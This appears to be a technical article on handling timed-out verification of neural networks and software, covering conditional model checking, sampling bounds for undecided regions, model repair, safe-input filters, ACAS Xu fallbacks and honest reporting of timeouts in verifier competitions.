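A model checker systematically explores the states that a program can reach. Conventionally, it reports that the program is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the check failed. If the check failed, all the work is lost. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the tool should instead always output a condition Ψ, where the program is correct as long as it stays in states that satisfy Ψ. If the proof is complete, Ψ is "true". After a timeout, Ψ describes the part the tool has verified, and a second tool checks only the states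 outside it.

One of their examples is a short program with two branches. The first branch counts to a million in a loop and then checks that the counter has reached a million. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. A verifier based on linear arithmetic can prove the check after the loop but can't reason about the product of two variables. A verifier that tracks concrete values can calculate the product immediately, but it would have to step through the loop and would probably run out of time or memory.

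Neither verifier can prove the whole program correct on its own. If the first one outputs the condition "correct, except possibly at the product", the second only has to check the product, and together they complete the proof.

Stopping the first tool early may sacrifice few results. In a technical report that preceded the paper, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) ran the value-tracking verifier on 44 programs. With a limit of 10 seconds per program, it took 230 seconds in total. Raising the limit to 15 minutes increased the total to 3,300 seconds, but the verifier solved only two more programs.

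Most software verifiers can't read such a condition. *Combining Verifiers in Conditional Model Checking via Reducers* (2019) describes a workaround in which a separate tool, the reducer, turns the unverified part into a standalone program. Any ordinary verifier can then check that program without being modified.

Learned models don't need a reducer when the first tool splits on inputs. The list of safe boxes serves as Ψ, and because verifiers already accept an input domain, the engineer can run a second verifier on the 29 undecided cells. If it proves 20 of them safe, the safe share rises from 62 to 82 percent, and the upper limit on the violation rate falls from 38 to 18 percent.

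The combined result is sound only if both tools are sound and check the same property of the same model. A tool that converts the network to its own format, or rounds differently, may be checking a slightly different function. The engineer should record which tool settled each cell, so that if one tool turns out to have a bug, only its cells go back to the undecided part.

#### Switching to a more precise verifier

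Liao and colleagues divide the work similarly for neural networks. Their program, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then passes the undecided images to a method based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A full MILP description of a network has a yes-or-no variable for whether each unsettled neuron is active, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

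Hybrid MILP gives integer variables only to the neurons that matter most and approximates the others with linear bounds. To choose these neurons, it first solves the problem with every neuron approximated, then uses that solution to estimate how much the result would change if a given neuron were exact. It repeats this layer by layer, so it makes many small solver calls instead of a few large ones.

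On the six hard networks, this method left 8 to 15 percent of the images undecided, compared with 20 to 58 percent for α,β-CROWN alone with its 2,000-second limit. For the digit classifier with 5 layers of 100 neurons, the undecided share was 13 percent instead of 50, and the average time per image was 46 seconds instead of 1,026. For the convolutional network, the undecided share was 11 percent instead of 20, with a slightly longer average time. On these problems, changing the method decided far more images than giving the solver an extra half hour.

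#### Sending timeouts to a proof assistant

The second method can also be much more general than the first. A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, whoever wrote them. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one, Lean, for questions on which automatic solvers time out.

LLM2Cert deals with dynamical systems, such as the equations of motion of a robot. A language model proposes a *certificate*, a formula that proves the system is stable or never enters an unsafe region, provided the formula meets several conditions. Most of these are inequalities that must hold for every state in a given set. LLM2Cert sends most of the conditions to automatic solvers with a limit of 30 seconds each. If the solvers time out or return an inconclusive answer, a language model tries to write a proof in Lean and uses the error messages to correct it.

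The language model may write only the proof and can't change the statement. The program rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions, so it won't accept a false result even if the language model is unreliable. If the language model finds no proof, the condition stays undecided.

In one example, a condition contains the cosine of a variable. Only one of the four automatic solvers could handle cosines, and it timed out. The language model's first two proofs contained errors, but Lean accepted the third, which relies partly on the fact that 1 + cos x is never negative.

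LLM2Cert found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems. With only the automatic solvers, the same program managed 57, and with only Lean it managed 60. Cao and colleagues then took the 81 finished certificates and gave them to the automatic solvers alone:

| Method | Certificates verified, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Automatic solvers, 30 s per condition | 58 |
| Automatic solvers, 900 s per condition | 59 |
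| Lean, 900 s per condition | 64 |
| Solvers first, then Lean where needed | 81 |

The last row is complete by construction, because the 81 certificates are the ones the combination had already verified. The first two rows are more informative for someone whose verification timed out, since a time limit 30 times as long added only one certificate.

Lean is too slow to be the first choice. It took an average of 512 seconds on the polynomial systems it could verify, compared with less than 2 seconds for the automatic solvers. In the combined run, only 43 of 296 conditions went to Lean, 13 of them after a timeout.

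These certificates are compact formulas that may have proofs of a few lines, whereas a neural network with thousands of neurons may have no comparably short proof. Cao and colleagues leave combining their method with neural certificates to future research, so their results don't show that a proof assistant would help when verification of an ordinary network times out.

### Testing the undecided part

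If no solver settles the 29 cells, the engineer can still test them. Suppose the engineer draws 300 random inputs from them, each time picking a random cell and then a random point in it, and the model satisfies the property on all 300.

Let p be the share of the undecided part that violates the property. Each random input meets the property with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all 300 do is

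(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 0.01, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. For any larger p it is smaller still. If 1 percent or more of the undecided part violated the property, 300 clean tests would therefore happen less than 5 percent of the time. This is what it means to say that p is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. (For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n.)

The violation rate for the whole domain is r = v + u·p, where v is the share proved violating and u is the undecided share. With v = 0.09 and u = 0.29,

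r ≤ 0.09 + 0.29 × 0.01 = 0.0929

or about 9.3 percent. The engineer now has three limits on the violation rate, and they don't all have the same standing:

| Limit on the violation rate | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 9% | Proved |
| At most 38% | Proved |
| At most 9.3% | Random tests, with 95 percent confidence |

The tests don't change the proved limits. All 300 samples could have missed a large failing region by chance, so the true rate could still be 38 percent. The undecided cells also remain undecided, so an input filter that requires proof of safety can't accept inputs from them.

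The proofs make the tests more informative. If the run had found no violating cells, so that 71 percent of the domain was proved safe, 300 clean tests in the other 29 percent would limit the overall violation rate to about 0.3 percent. Without the proofs, the engineer would need more than 1,000 clean tests across the whole domain for the same limit.

If some tests fail, the same reasoning gives a higher limit. With 3 failures in 300, p is below about 2.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the overall rate is below about 9.7 percent. Each failure is also a counterexample, so it proves that its cell isn't safe.

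A sample of 300 makes sense when each test is expensive, for example because an appraiser has to judge the price. But a computer can check the price floor without an appraiser, and it can run a small network on a million random inputs in about a second, so the engineer could test three million. If none failed, p would be below one in a million with 95 percent confidence.

Attacks that search for violations are also worth running, but they don't choose inputs at random, so 300 failed attempts don't count as 300 random tests that found no violation.

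#### Precedents in software verification

The idea of testing only what a proof has left open comes from ordinary software. In *Just test what you cannot verify!*, Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim (2015) use the partial results of a verification run to build a *residual program*, which they pass to standard testing tools. In a summary with the same title, Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim (2016) explain that this program contains only the paths with unproven assertions, and report that it reduced the testing effort and that verification plus testing was faster than complete verification. The combined result is only as reliable as the testing. For a learned model, the list of undecided boxes serves the same purpose as the residual program.

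*Reliability Analysis in Symbolic PathFinder* (Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser, 2013) measures how much of a program's expected use an incomplete analysis covered. It sorts execution paths into those that succeed, those that fail and those the analysis cut off before the end. It then calculates the probability of each group from a usage profile, which states how often each input occurs. The lower the probability of the unfinished paths, the greater the confidence in the result. *Model Checker Execution Reports* (2016) notes that this kind of approach needs a usage profile and a finite range for every input variable.

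This use of "confidence" differs from the statistical one. If 5 percent of customers' houses fall in the undecided cells, the analysis has covered 95 percent of expected use. Nobody has tested anything at that point, and all of the remaining 5 percent could fail. The 95 percent in the sampling example is how often the testing procedure avoids a wrong conclusion. The phrase "95 percent confidence" alone could mean either.

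#### When the samples don't match real use

The limit of 9.3 percent applies to inputs drawn evenly from the whole domain, but customers don't choose houses that way. Suppose, as before, that 1 percent of their houses fall in the violating cells and 5 percent in the undecided ones. The 300 clean tests don't establish that the model fails on at most 1 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.05 percent of customers' houses, because those houses may not be spread evenly within the undecided cells.

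That conclusion could be badly wrong. The failures might fill a corner with only 0.5 percent of the undecided volume, which 300 evenly drawn samples would miss about 22 percent of the time. If the corner consists of a common type of house, it might contain 40 percent of the customers' houses in the undecided part. The model would then fail on 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 percent of all customers' houses.

To get a limit for customers, the engineer has to sample from their houses. If 300 randomly chosen customer houses from the undecided cells all pass, the limit of 1.05 percent is justified. Even 40 passing houses would limit the failure rate in the undecided part to about 7.2 percent. Because so few customers' houses fall there, the overall rate would then be limited to about 1.4 percent.

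Past customers are a good sample only if future customers resemble them. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Three hundred nearly identical houses from one new development provide much less information than 300 unrelated ones. Limits from random testing do not apply if someone is deliberately looking for inputs that break the model, because that person will choose inputs from the small region where it fails.

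The engineer's own program can also introduce weighting errors. If the undecided boxes differ in size, drawing the same number of samples from each gives too much weight to the small ones. To get a limit by volume, the program has to choose each box with probability proportional to its volume.

#### When sampling stops at a convenient moment

A sound solver's bounds are valid whenever the engineer stops it, but the 95 percent confidence level holds only if the engineer fixed the number of tests before the results came in.

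Suppose exactly 1 percent of the undecided part fails, so that "below 1 percent" is false. An engineer who plans 300 tests has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures and making the false claim. If one test fails, the engineer might add 173 more. If those all pass, the total is one failure in 473 tests, and the standard calculation again gives an upper limit just below 1 percent. Allowing this extension raises the chance of a false claim from about 5 to 7.5 percent, and each further extension raises it again.

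Discarding bad batches is worse. If the engineer throws away every batch of 300 that contains a failure and starts again, the chance of getting at least one clean batch in 20 attempts is about 63 percent. An engineer can do this without intending to deceive, for example when a failure prompts them to fix a minor error in the test script and rerun everything with new random inputs.

The simplest protection is to write down the number of tests and the sampling method in advance, and to count every test. An engineer who wants the option of a second look can plan for it by allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error at each look, which keeps the total at 5 percent or less. The first look then requires 368 clean tests instead of 299 to support the claim that p is below 1 percent.

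## Using a partial failure region to retrain, repair or restrict the model

A stopped run that has found failures leaves the engineer with something to use, even though part of the domain is still undecided. The engineer can retrain the model on new inputs from the region where the failures lie, repair it until the known failures disappear, or restrict it by sending some inputs elsewhere. What the region has to provide depends on the use:

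- Repair needs examples. Any inputs that really break the property will do, even if they all lie close together.
- Retraining on inputs drawn from the region needs a description of where the model fails. The region should consist mostly of violating inputs, or most of the draws will miss the failures.
- A filter that blocks the region needs coverage, which means that every violating input must lie inside it.

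A run with at least one sat answer always supplies examples. Its boxes may not describe the failure region well, and the run can't establish coverage until the last solver call returns.

### Drawing training data from the region

Retraining on random inputs from the violation range of an interrupted verification, as Sato and colleagues suggested, requires first running the model on each input to see whether it fails. In the example with two patches, the model would fail on only about 250 of 1,000 random inputs from the second box.

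Each failing input then needs a correct label, which the property doesn't supply. From the price floor, an engineer can tell that 40,000 is too low for a certain house, but not whether the house is worth 90,000 or 3 million. Labeling every failing house 50,001 would teach the model to meet the floor with wrong prices. Someone, perhaps an appraiser, has to find the right price, and some inputs don't have one. A violation range from the house-price study includes houses with a living room of 7,500 square feet and 33 bedrooms, for which an appraiser would have no comparable sales. Rejecting such a house makes more sense than training on it.

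Reinforcement learning avoids the labeling problem because the engineer only has to recognize a bad outcome, not know the right action in a dangerous situation. It trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in a simulator that rewards good outcomes and penalizes bad ones. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, used this to train agents more heavily where they had failed. Each time a simulated robot hit an obstacle, for example, their method put a small box around the sensor readings from just before the collision, then merged boxes that nearly coincided. Later training episodes started inside one of these boxes with probability ε and anywhere in the environment otherwise, and ε fell as training went on.

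These boxes come from failures during training rather than from a verifier, but they are just as partial as the boxes from a stopped run. They surround the failures that occurred, without evidence that they cover the rest.

Marzari and colleagues compared separate agents trained with and without these restarts, rather than one agent before and after. The table gives the share of training steps in which agents broke a limit. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and the versions in the table raise the penalty while an agent exceeds its limit.

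| Task | PPO, no restarts | PPO, restarts | TRPO, no restarts | TRPO, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged runner with a speed limit | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
| Two-legged runner with a speed limit | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid, no overloads | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Robot navigation, no collisions | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

All of these agents stayed within their limits by the end of training, so the gains were fewer violations during training. Marzari and colleagues also used a verifier to measure what share of three of the boxes would lead to a collision with the finished robot controllers. The share was lower with restarts in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the third box, it was 0.22 percent with restarts and 0.59 percent without them for PPO, but 1 percent with restarts and 0.8 percent without them for TRPO. All three boxes came from the regions used for the restarts, so the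 comparison doesn't show whether failures became more common elsewhere.

The power grid was the only task where restarts made violations more frequent, although the agents eventually learned to manage the grid better. It was also the task that the boxes described poorly. The method assumes that situations close to a violation are dangerous too, and Marzari and colleagues note that this doesn't hold in highly nonlinear systems such as power grids. For the power grid, they restarted agents from the exact situations that had led to violations.

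### Repairing the model one counterexample at a time

Repair is a loop: find a counterexample, change the model so that it passes, and verify again. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, automated this for neural networks. Their program searches for the input with the lowest margin. It then resumes training with a penalty for each counterexample:

new loss = original loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −mᵢ)

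Here mᵢ is the margin at counterexample i, and μᵢ is a weight that starts at 1. Suppose the network prices a house at 40,000, which is 10,000 below the floor. The margin is −10,000, so the house adds 10,000 to the loss. If further training raises the price to 47,000, the house still fails, and the program doubles the weight, so the penalty is 2 × 3,000 = 6,000. The program continues until every known counterexample passes, then searches for new ones.

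This penalty doesn't require a correct label, because it disappears once the price reaches the floor. The repaired price satisfies the property but may not be accurate, so an engineer who needs accurate prices for these houses still has to find labels. The original training data stays in the loss to keep the other prices accurate.

When the search finds no more counterexamples, the program calls a verifier, usually only once per repair. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop resumes.

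Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 cases in which an ACAS Xu network violated a property, with a limit of three hours each. It produced a repaired and verified network in 28 cases. The verifier returned "unknown" in two others, and the remaining six reached the time limit. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on a median of 99.5 percent of random inputs. Another tool, nRepair, succeeded in 29 cases and took a median of 10 seconds, compared with 573 for SpecRepair, but its networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6 percent of inputs.

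So eight of the 36 attempts ended without a proof. In those cases, the engineer is in the same position as after an interrupted run, but with a different model.

Repairing many of a digit classifier's failures together was harder than repairing them one at a time. The aim was to stop small changes to certain pictures from changing the labels the classifier gave them. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases when it repaired one picture at a time, in all 10 when it repaired ten together, and in 3 of 4 when it repaired 25 together. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 97.8 percent to a median of 96.0 percent after single-picture repairs and about 93 percent after the larger ones.

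#### Whether the loop ends

Fixing one failure can create another, so the loop might never finish. Boetius and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that it ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons if the property is also linear. They also proved that it can run forever for neural networks if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. Each repair might push the failures further out without removing them. Every variable in the house-price domain has limits, so failures can't move outward indefinitely there, but that alone doesn't prove that the loop will end. Boetius and colleagues left conditions closer to practical network repair for future work.

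In their experiments, repair worked even with verifiers that stop at the first counterexample and with search programs that can't prove anything, and both could save time. An engineer whose stopped run found only a handful of arbitrary failures may therefore still be able to repair the model. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, however, repaired more networks when they used the worst violation their search could find. If the run has produced dozens of counterexamples, it is sensible to start with the houses priced furthest below the floor.

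### A changed model needs new proofs

An unsat answer applies only to the model the solver checked. The solver's formula encodes that model, so changing even one weight produces a new formula that the solver hasn't checked. After retraining or repair, all 62 safe cells in the 100-cell record become undecided again. The nine violating cells do too, although the engineer can quickly rerun their counterexamples on the new model. Any that still fail are counterexamples for the new model as well, while a pass shows only that the one input is fixed.

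Even a little more training can move a model's failures to different inputs. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. For one agent, they measured how much of the input space led to unsafe moves in each grid cell, at four points during the last 60 training updates. In one corner of the grid, the unsafe share fell to zero within 40 updates, while in a cell on the opposite side it rose about tenfold over all 60 updates. The four versions of the agent performed almost the same in ordinary tests. Corsi and colleagues didn't try a targeted repair, but they warn that fixing one unsafe region may create others.

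Training a new model from scratch changes the failure region even more. Corsi and colleagues started each of four robot navigation controllers in situations close to its own known failures, and the controllers collided in 17 to 21 percent of runs. When the same four started close to the failures of a fifth controller, trained in the same way, they collided in only 1 to 3 percent of runs, about their normal rate. A filter built for an old model may therefore block inputs that its replacement handles well and miss inputs on which the replacement fails.

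An engineer can reuse some proofs after changing the model if they know how far the output has moved. Suppose the engineer adds one tree to a boosted ensemble, with leaf values from −4,000 to 6,000. The new tree can't lower any price by more than 4,000. If the old run showed that every price in a cell was at least 58,000, every new price there is at least 54,000, so the cell is still safe. A cell with an old lower bound of 52,000 has to go back to the solver. This works only if the tool saved its bounds along with its verdicts. Retraining a neural network usually changes all of its weights, and bounding the effect of that change is itself a verification problem.

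Another way to keep old proofs is to leave the original model in place. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe nRepair as sending violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. If a fixed rule on the inputs determines which network is used, a proof about the original still holds for every box whose inputs all go to the original.

Most changes to the model require the engineer to verify it again. Engineers can save time by running short searches while the model is still changing and leaving the long verification run for the version that will go into service.

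### How the search shapes the region

The place where a search begins can determine what a stopped run has to show for itself. In the example with two patches, the solver's first violating input was (3,4), and after nine calls the program had a box around the larger patch. If the solver had returned (8.5,8.5) first, the same nine calls would have produced the box around the smaller patch:

| First violating input | Violating share of the box | Share of all failures inside the box |
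|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | 100% | 80% |
| (8.5,8.5) | 25% | 20% |

Both rows describe the same model. An engineer who saw only the second box might conclude that the model fails in a small, scattered region near the top of both ranges, when most of the failures are elsewhere.

The search method also biases the partial results. An optimizer tends to find the worst outputs first, so it is unlikely to find a broad region where the price is just below the floor until late in the run. A program that examines the most probable boxes first finds large solid patches of failures long before thin or tiny ones. A time limit on each solver call skews the results toward parts of the domain where the model is simple enough for the solver to finish.

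Testing is biased in a different way, because its results depend on where the agents start. Corsi and colleagues tested 25 versions of their grid agents for about 120,000 moves each, and none collided. A verifier then found unsafe inputs for agents from all five training runs, making up 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the input domain. When the agents started close to those inputs, they collided at average rates of 1.1 to 2.1 percent. Starting from known failures is a good way to find more of them, but the collision rate measured there can't be used as the rate in normal use.

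Bias also makes it easy to overestimate the effect of retraining. Suppose retraining completely fixes the smaller patch and leaves the rest unchanged. The violation rate falls from 25 percent to zero inside the second box, but only from 5 percent to 4 percent over the whole domain. To judge a retrained model fairly, the engineer needs fresh random inputs from the whole domain or a new verification run, and should keep both separate from the retraining data.

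An engineer who expects an interruption can reduce the bias by dividing the domain into cells and searching each one briefly before searching any of them for longer. The search will still miss some failures, but it will not leave a large part of the domain entirely unexamined just because the first counterexample was elsewhere.

### Listing failures or admitting only safe inputs

A filter that blocks only the known failures still admits inputs from boxes that the solver didn't examine or couldn't resolve. Admitting only inputs from boxes proved safe avoids this problem. That approach works with a run stopped at any point, but it rejects more inputs.

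The 100-cell record shows the difference, both when the run first stops and after it resumes and settles 14 more cells:

| | First stop | After resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe, violating and undecided | 62, 9 and 29 | 72, 13 and 15 |
| Cells rejected by a filter that lists failures | 9 | 13 |
| Undecided cells that this filter lets through | 29 | 15 |
| Cells rejected by a filter that admits only safe cells | 38 | 28 |
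| Undecided cells that this filter lets through | 0 | 0 |

The filter that lists failures rejects only 9 cells, but 29 of the 91 it accepts are undecided, so up to 32 percent of the inputs it accepts could be failures. As the run continues, this filter rejects more cells and the other filter rejects fewer.

If the solver wrongly marks a cell as safe, both filters let it through. If it wrongly marks a safe cell as violating, both reject some good inputs, which is inconvenient but safe. The filters differ on cells that the solver never finished. One rejects them, which is harmless, while the other admits them and may let a failure through.

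Counting cells may exaggerate how many customers the stricter filter turns away. In the earlier example, 1 percent of customers' houses fell in the violating cells and 5 percent in the undecided ones. A filter that rejects only the violating cells would turn away 1 percent of customers, and one that admits only safe cells would turn away 6 percent. The model could fail on up to 5.1 percent of the houses that the first filter accepts, and turning away the extra 5 percent of customers eliminates those possible failures.

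Whether to reject inputs in the undecided cells depends on what a rejection and a failure cost. Suppose that rejected houses go to an appraiser, and that tests on customers' houses show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails on less than 1 percent of the houses in undecided cells. Appraising 100 of these houses would prevent at most one bad price on average. If a bad price costs less than 100 appraisals, letting the undecided houses through is cheaper. If it costs far more, or if nobody has tested those cells, rejecting them is the better choice. The engineer can also reject only the houses in the undecided cells that contain the most expensive houses.

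### Falling back on a trusted answer

The stricter filter is much more attractive when a trustworthy answer already exists for every rejected input, as in the collision-avoidance system with the "safety net" described earlier. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed that system in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* for a reduced problem with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The network passed the check on a box of inputs if the original lookup table could also give every advisory that the network could give in that box.

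A fast, incomplete verifier ran first, taking about 15 minutes per network. Two complete solvers then ran for another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. Stopping after the first 15 minutes would have produced an equally safe system with a larger stored extract of the table. After the long run, the extract took up less than 0.2 megabytes, compared with more than 100 megabytes for the networks and about 4 gigabytes for the full table.

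The boxes that needed the slow solvers were mostly those where the system orders a turn. Average agreement with the table can hide poor agreement in these situations. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the table. The networks agreed with it on 92 to 99 percent of points where no maneuver is necessary, but on only 57 to 70 percent of points where the table orders a turn. A fallback for these networks would rarely be used in ordinary flight but would often be needed in a dangerous encounter, so it has to be fast and reliable.

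*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops the argument that a manufacturer would present to regulators, with ACAS Xu as its example. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published the first openly available version of the design, for two simplified systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. They didn't use a verifier. Their system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest point on a fixed grid before it consults the network, so the network only ever receives a finite number of inputs. They ran it on all of them and stored the correct answer wherever it was wrong:

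| System | Grid points the networks get right | Networks | Stored answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The network's error rate was only about 2 percent, but the stored answers still made up 99 percent of the vertical system's size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the total size to about 20 MiB. A less accurate network would make the system larger but no less correct, because the system stores an answer for every case the network gets wrong.

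This approach replaces the solver with an exhaustive test, which has a predictable running time. But the guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the system gives the advisory for the nearest point, and the test doesn't show whether that advisory suits the aircraft's exact position. The boxes of Damour and colleagues, by contrast, covered continuous ranges. The grid must also be small enough to test in full. With seven inputs and 100 values for each, the house-price model would have 100 trillion grid points.

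If a reference table exists, the engineer may not need a learned model. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into decision diagrams, which test one bit of the input at a time and share any branches that lead to the same results. Each of the five tables covers nearly 90 million situations. Reordering the tests reduced the diagram for one table from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagrams give exactly the same advisory as the table for every situation in the table, so they need no fallback. They also make verification much easier, because checking a property takes only standard operations on the diagram.

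## How to report a timeout

Many verification reports cover a list of separate questions instead of one domain. Suppose the engineer takes 100 houses from last year's sales and asks, for each one, whether an error of up to 1 percent in the measurements could change the predicted price by more than 5 percent. Each house is one instance, with its own solver call and time limit. The solver proves 60 houses safe, finds a violation for 25 and times out on 15.

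The share of safe houses then depends on what the engineer does with the timeouts:

| Treatment of the 15 timeouts | Share of houses reported safe |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 of 85, or 71% |
| Count them as failures | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Count them as safe | 75 of 100, or 75% |

The run shows only that the true share lies between 60 and 75 percent. Readers can work out every figure in the table from the three counts, but if a report gives only "71 percent safe", they can't tell that anything timed out.

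### When each convention is defensible

Counting timeouts as failures suits a decision that requires proof. If customers get an automatic quote only for houses with a proof, the 15 undecided houses go to an appraiser along with the 25 with violations, and the other 60 percent get the automatic quote. It is accurate to report that 60 percent were proved safe, but not that 40 percent are unsafe, because the solver found violations for only 25 houses.

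The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no small change to the picture alters the label. A timeout counts against the network. This convention can mislead when two models being compared time out at different rates. Ladner and colleagues report figures for two of Konstantin Kaulen's image classifiers, a standard network and a wider version.

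| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Accuracy with timeouts dropped | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 70.7% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 70.4% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The standard network is almost 6 points better by certified accuracy. The two networks are practically equal when timeouts are dropped, and the ranges allow for the wide network being more robust. The published figures establish that the verifier can prove more about the standard network within 1,000 seconds per picture. That may be a good reason to choose the standard network, but it doesn't establish that the network is more robust.

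Counting timeouts as safe gives only the upper end of the range. "We found no violation for 75 houses" is true and may help someone looking for bugs, but many readers will mistake it for a proof.

Dropping timeouts means assuming that the timed-out instances are safe at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable when they lack an answer for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. If the engineer had worked through the houses in random order and the power had failed after 85 of them, the remaining 15 would be a random selection and 71 percent would be a fair estimate. The house in progress would be a small exception, since a slow instance is more likely to be running when the power fails. Dropping timeouts is also harmless when there are too few to change the conclusion, provided the report gives their number.

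### Why dropping biases the figure

Dropping the instances that time out removes the ones the solver found hard, and difficulty is related to the answer. A solver with a good attack but weak bounds finds most of the violations and few of the proofs, so dropping its timeouts makes the model look worse than it is. The bias is reversed if the solver has good bounds but a weak attack.

Both errors are visible in the 2026 competition results, because stronger tools settled many of the instances that weaker ones left open:

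| Tool and problem set | Safe | Violated | No answer | Safe share, rest dropped | Possible range | True safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, lifetime of aircraft parts | 45 | 0 | 17 | 100% | 73% to 100% | 73% |
| SuperSimple, ACAS Xu | 54 | 38 | 94 | 59% | 29% to 80% | 75% |
| SuperSimple, color photographs | 0 | 33 | 167 | 0% | 0% to 84% | 64% to 84% |

In the first row, the verifier CORA proved every property that holds but got credit for none of the 17 violations. A report that dropped the open instances would have shown these networks meeting every property. In the last row, SuperSimple found every violation that α,β-CROWN found but proved nothing, so dropping the open instances would have shown the networks violating every property, when they meet at least 64 percent of them. (α,β-CROWN left 40 of these 200 instances open, so the true share is known only as a range.) In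 all three cases, the full range was wide but contained the true share.

Some of these instances had no answer for reasons other than the time limit. SuperSimple, for example, often returns "unknown" early because it never splits. The bias is the same, because these instances were also hard for the method.

#### Instances that every tool solved

Data from König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, show that keeping only the instances that every verifier finished can badly distort a comparison, even though it looks even-handed. König ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each classifier, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

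Five of the verifiers ran on ordinary processors. On the 2,500 instances with ReLU networks that recognize digits, at least one of the five reached an answer for 1,913, but all five did so for only 42:

| Instances kept | Number | Share safe |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one verifier | 1,913 | 91% |
| Solved by all five | 42 | 10% |

Almost all of the 42 instances that every tool could solve were violations, presumably because violations are easier to solve. Anyone who described the networks from these instances alone would have concluded that nearly every picture is vulnerable.

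The same numbers show that a timeout depends on both the verifier and the instance. "This property timed out" is therefore incomplete without the verifier's name, since another verifier might have settled the property in seconds. König similarly objects to ranking tools by total score, because totals hide which instances each tool solved, and a tool with a low total may settle instances that the top-ranked tool can't. According to König, the field also has no agreed protocol for such evaluations, so conventions vary from paper to paper. For example, where verifiers contradicted each other, König recorded the instance as safe, because some of the tools don't return a counterexample that can be checked. The competition instead accepts the violation if its counterexample passes the test.

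#### Instances chosen for their difficulty

The choice of instances can matter more than the treatment of timeouts. For one set in the competition, the proposers removed every picture for which a quick attack found a violation or a simple method found a proof. For another set of 60 instances, Kaulen deliberately included 18 that had already timed out after 1,000 seconds. The best tool settled 63 percent of that set, but it had settled 95 percent of the full, unselected list of 60,000 questions about the same networks.

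Both figures are correct, but 63 percent describes a collection of hard problems and would describe the networks poorly. The engineer with the 100 houses has to report how the houses got on the list, especially if an earlier, faster check had already removed the easy ones.

### What a competition score leaves out

Many published results for verifiers come from the yearly competition, so its scoring affects what readers see. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points. A timeout, an error or an "unknown" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same rules for the 2025 edition, and the organizers kept them for 2026.

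The rules favor caution, which is sensible for safety work because a false proof can do far more harm than a missing one. Guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses (about 94 percent) are right. On the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, the verifier nnenum gave 183 correct answers and one that counted as wrong, for 1,680 points. NNV finished ahead with 1,770 points, from 177 correct answers and no wrong ones.

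A verifier that has closed all but one of 10,000 branches at the time limit scores zero, the same as one that crashed on startup. This scoring is fair in a contest about yes-or-no questions, but it gives developers no reason to save the safe boxes or the current bounds, which someone with an interrupted run needs most.

Several other things are invisible in the scores:

- The points don't distinguish a proof from a good guess. SobolBox, which infers safety from samples, earned full points for 115 "unsat" answers on ACAS Xu because nobody produced a counterexample to any of them.
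- A score of 100 on a problem set means only that no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN got 100 on Kaulen's difficult set with 22 of the 60 instances unanswered.
- The results tables omit any tool that timed out on every instance of a set. CORA and ACT both list Kaulen's set among those they entered, but neither appears in its table. A reader who sees only the table can't tell a complete failure from a tool that never took part.

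The last practice is easy to repeat by accident. If a spreadsheet has rows only for finished calls, it omits the calls that timed out, and counting the rows gives too small a total. The engineer should start with a list of all the instances and then fill in the answers, so that any instance without an answer shows up as a blank.

### "Timed out" needs a limit, a clock and a machine

The competition's rules allow six hours for a problem set, and the 116-second limit for ACAS Xu is almost exactly that time divided by its 186 instances. The limit therefore has little to do with how hard the problems are. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within it. A timeout today is thus very different evidence from a timeout in the original study, where some checks ran for days.

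Limits also vary widely within one competition, from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of one hour for a set of six aerospace problems. CORA's developers chose a limit of 30 seconds for their own set to encourage fast verification.

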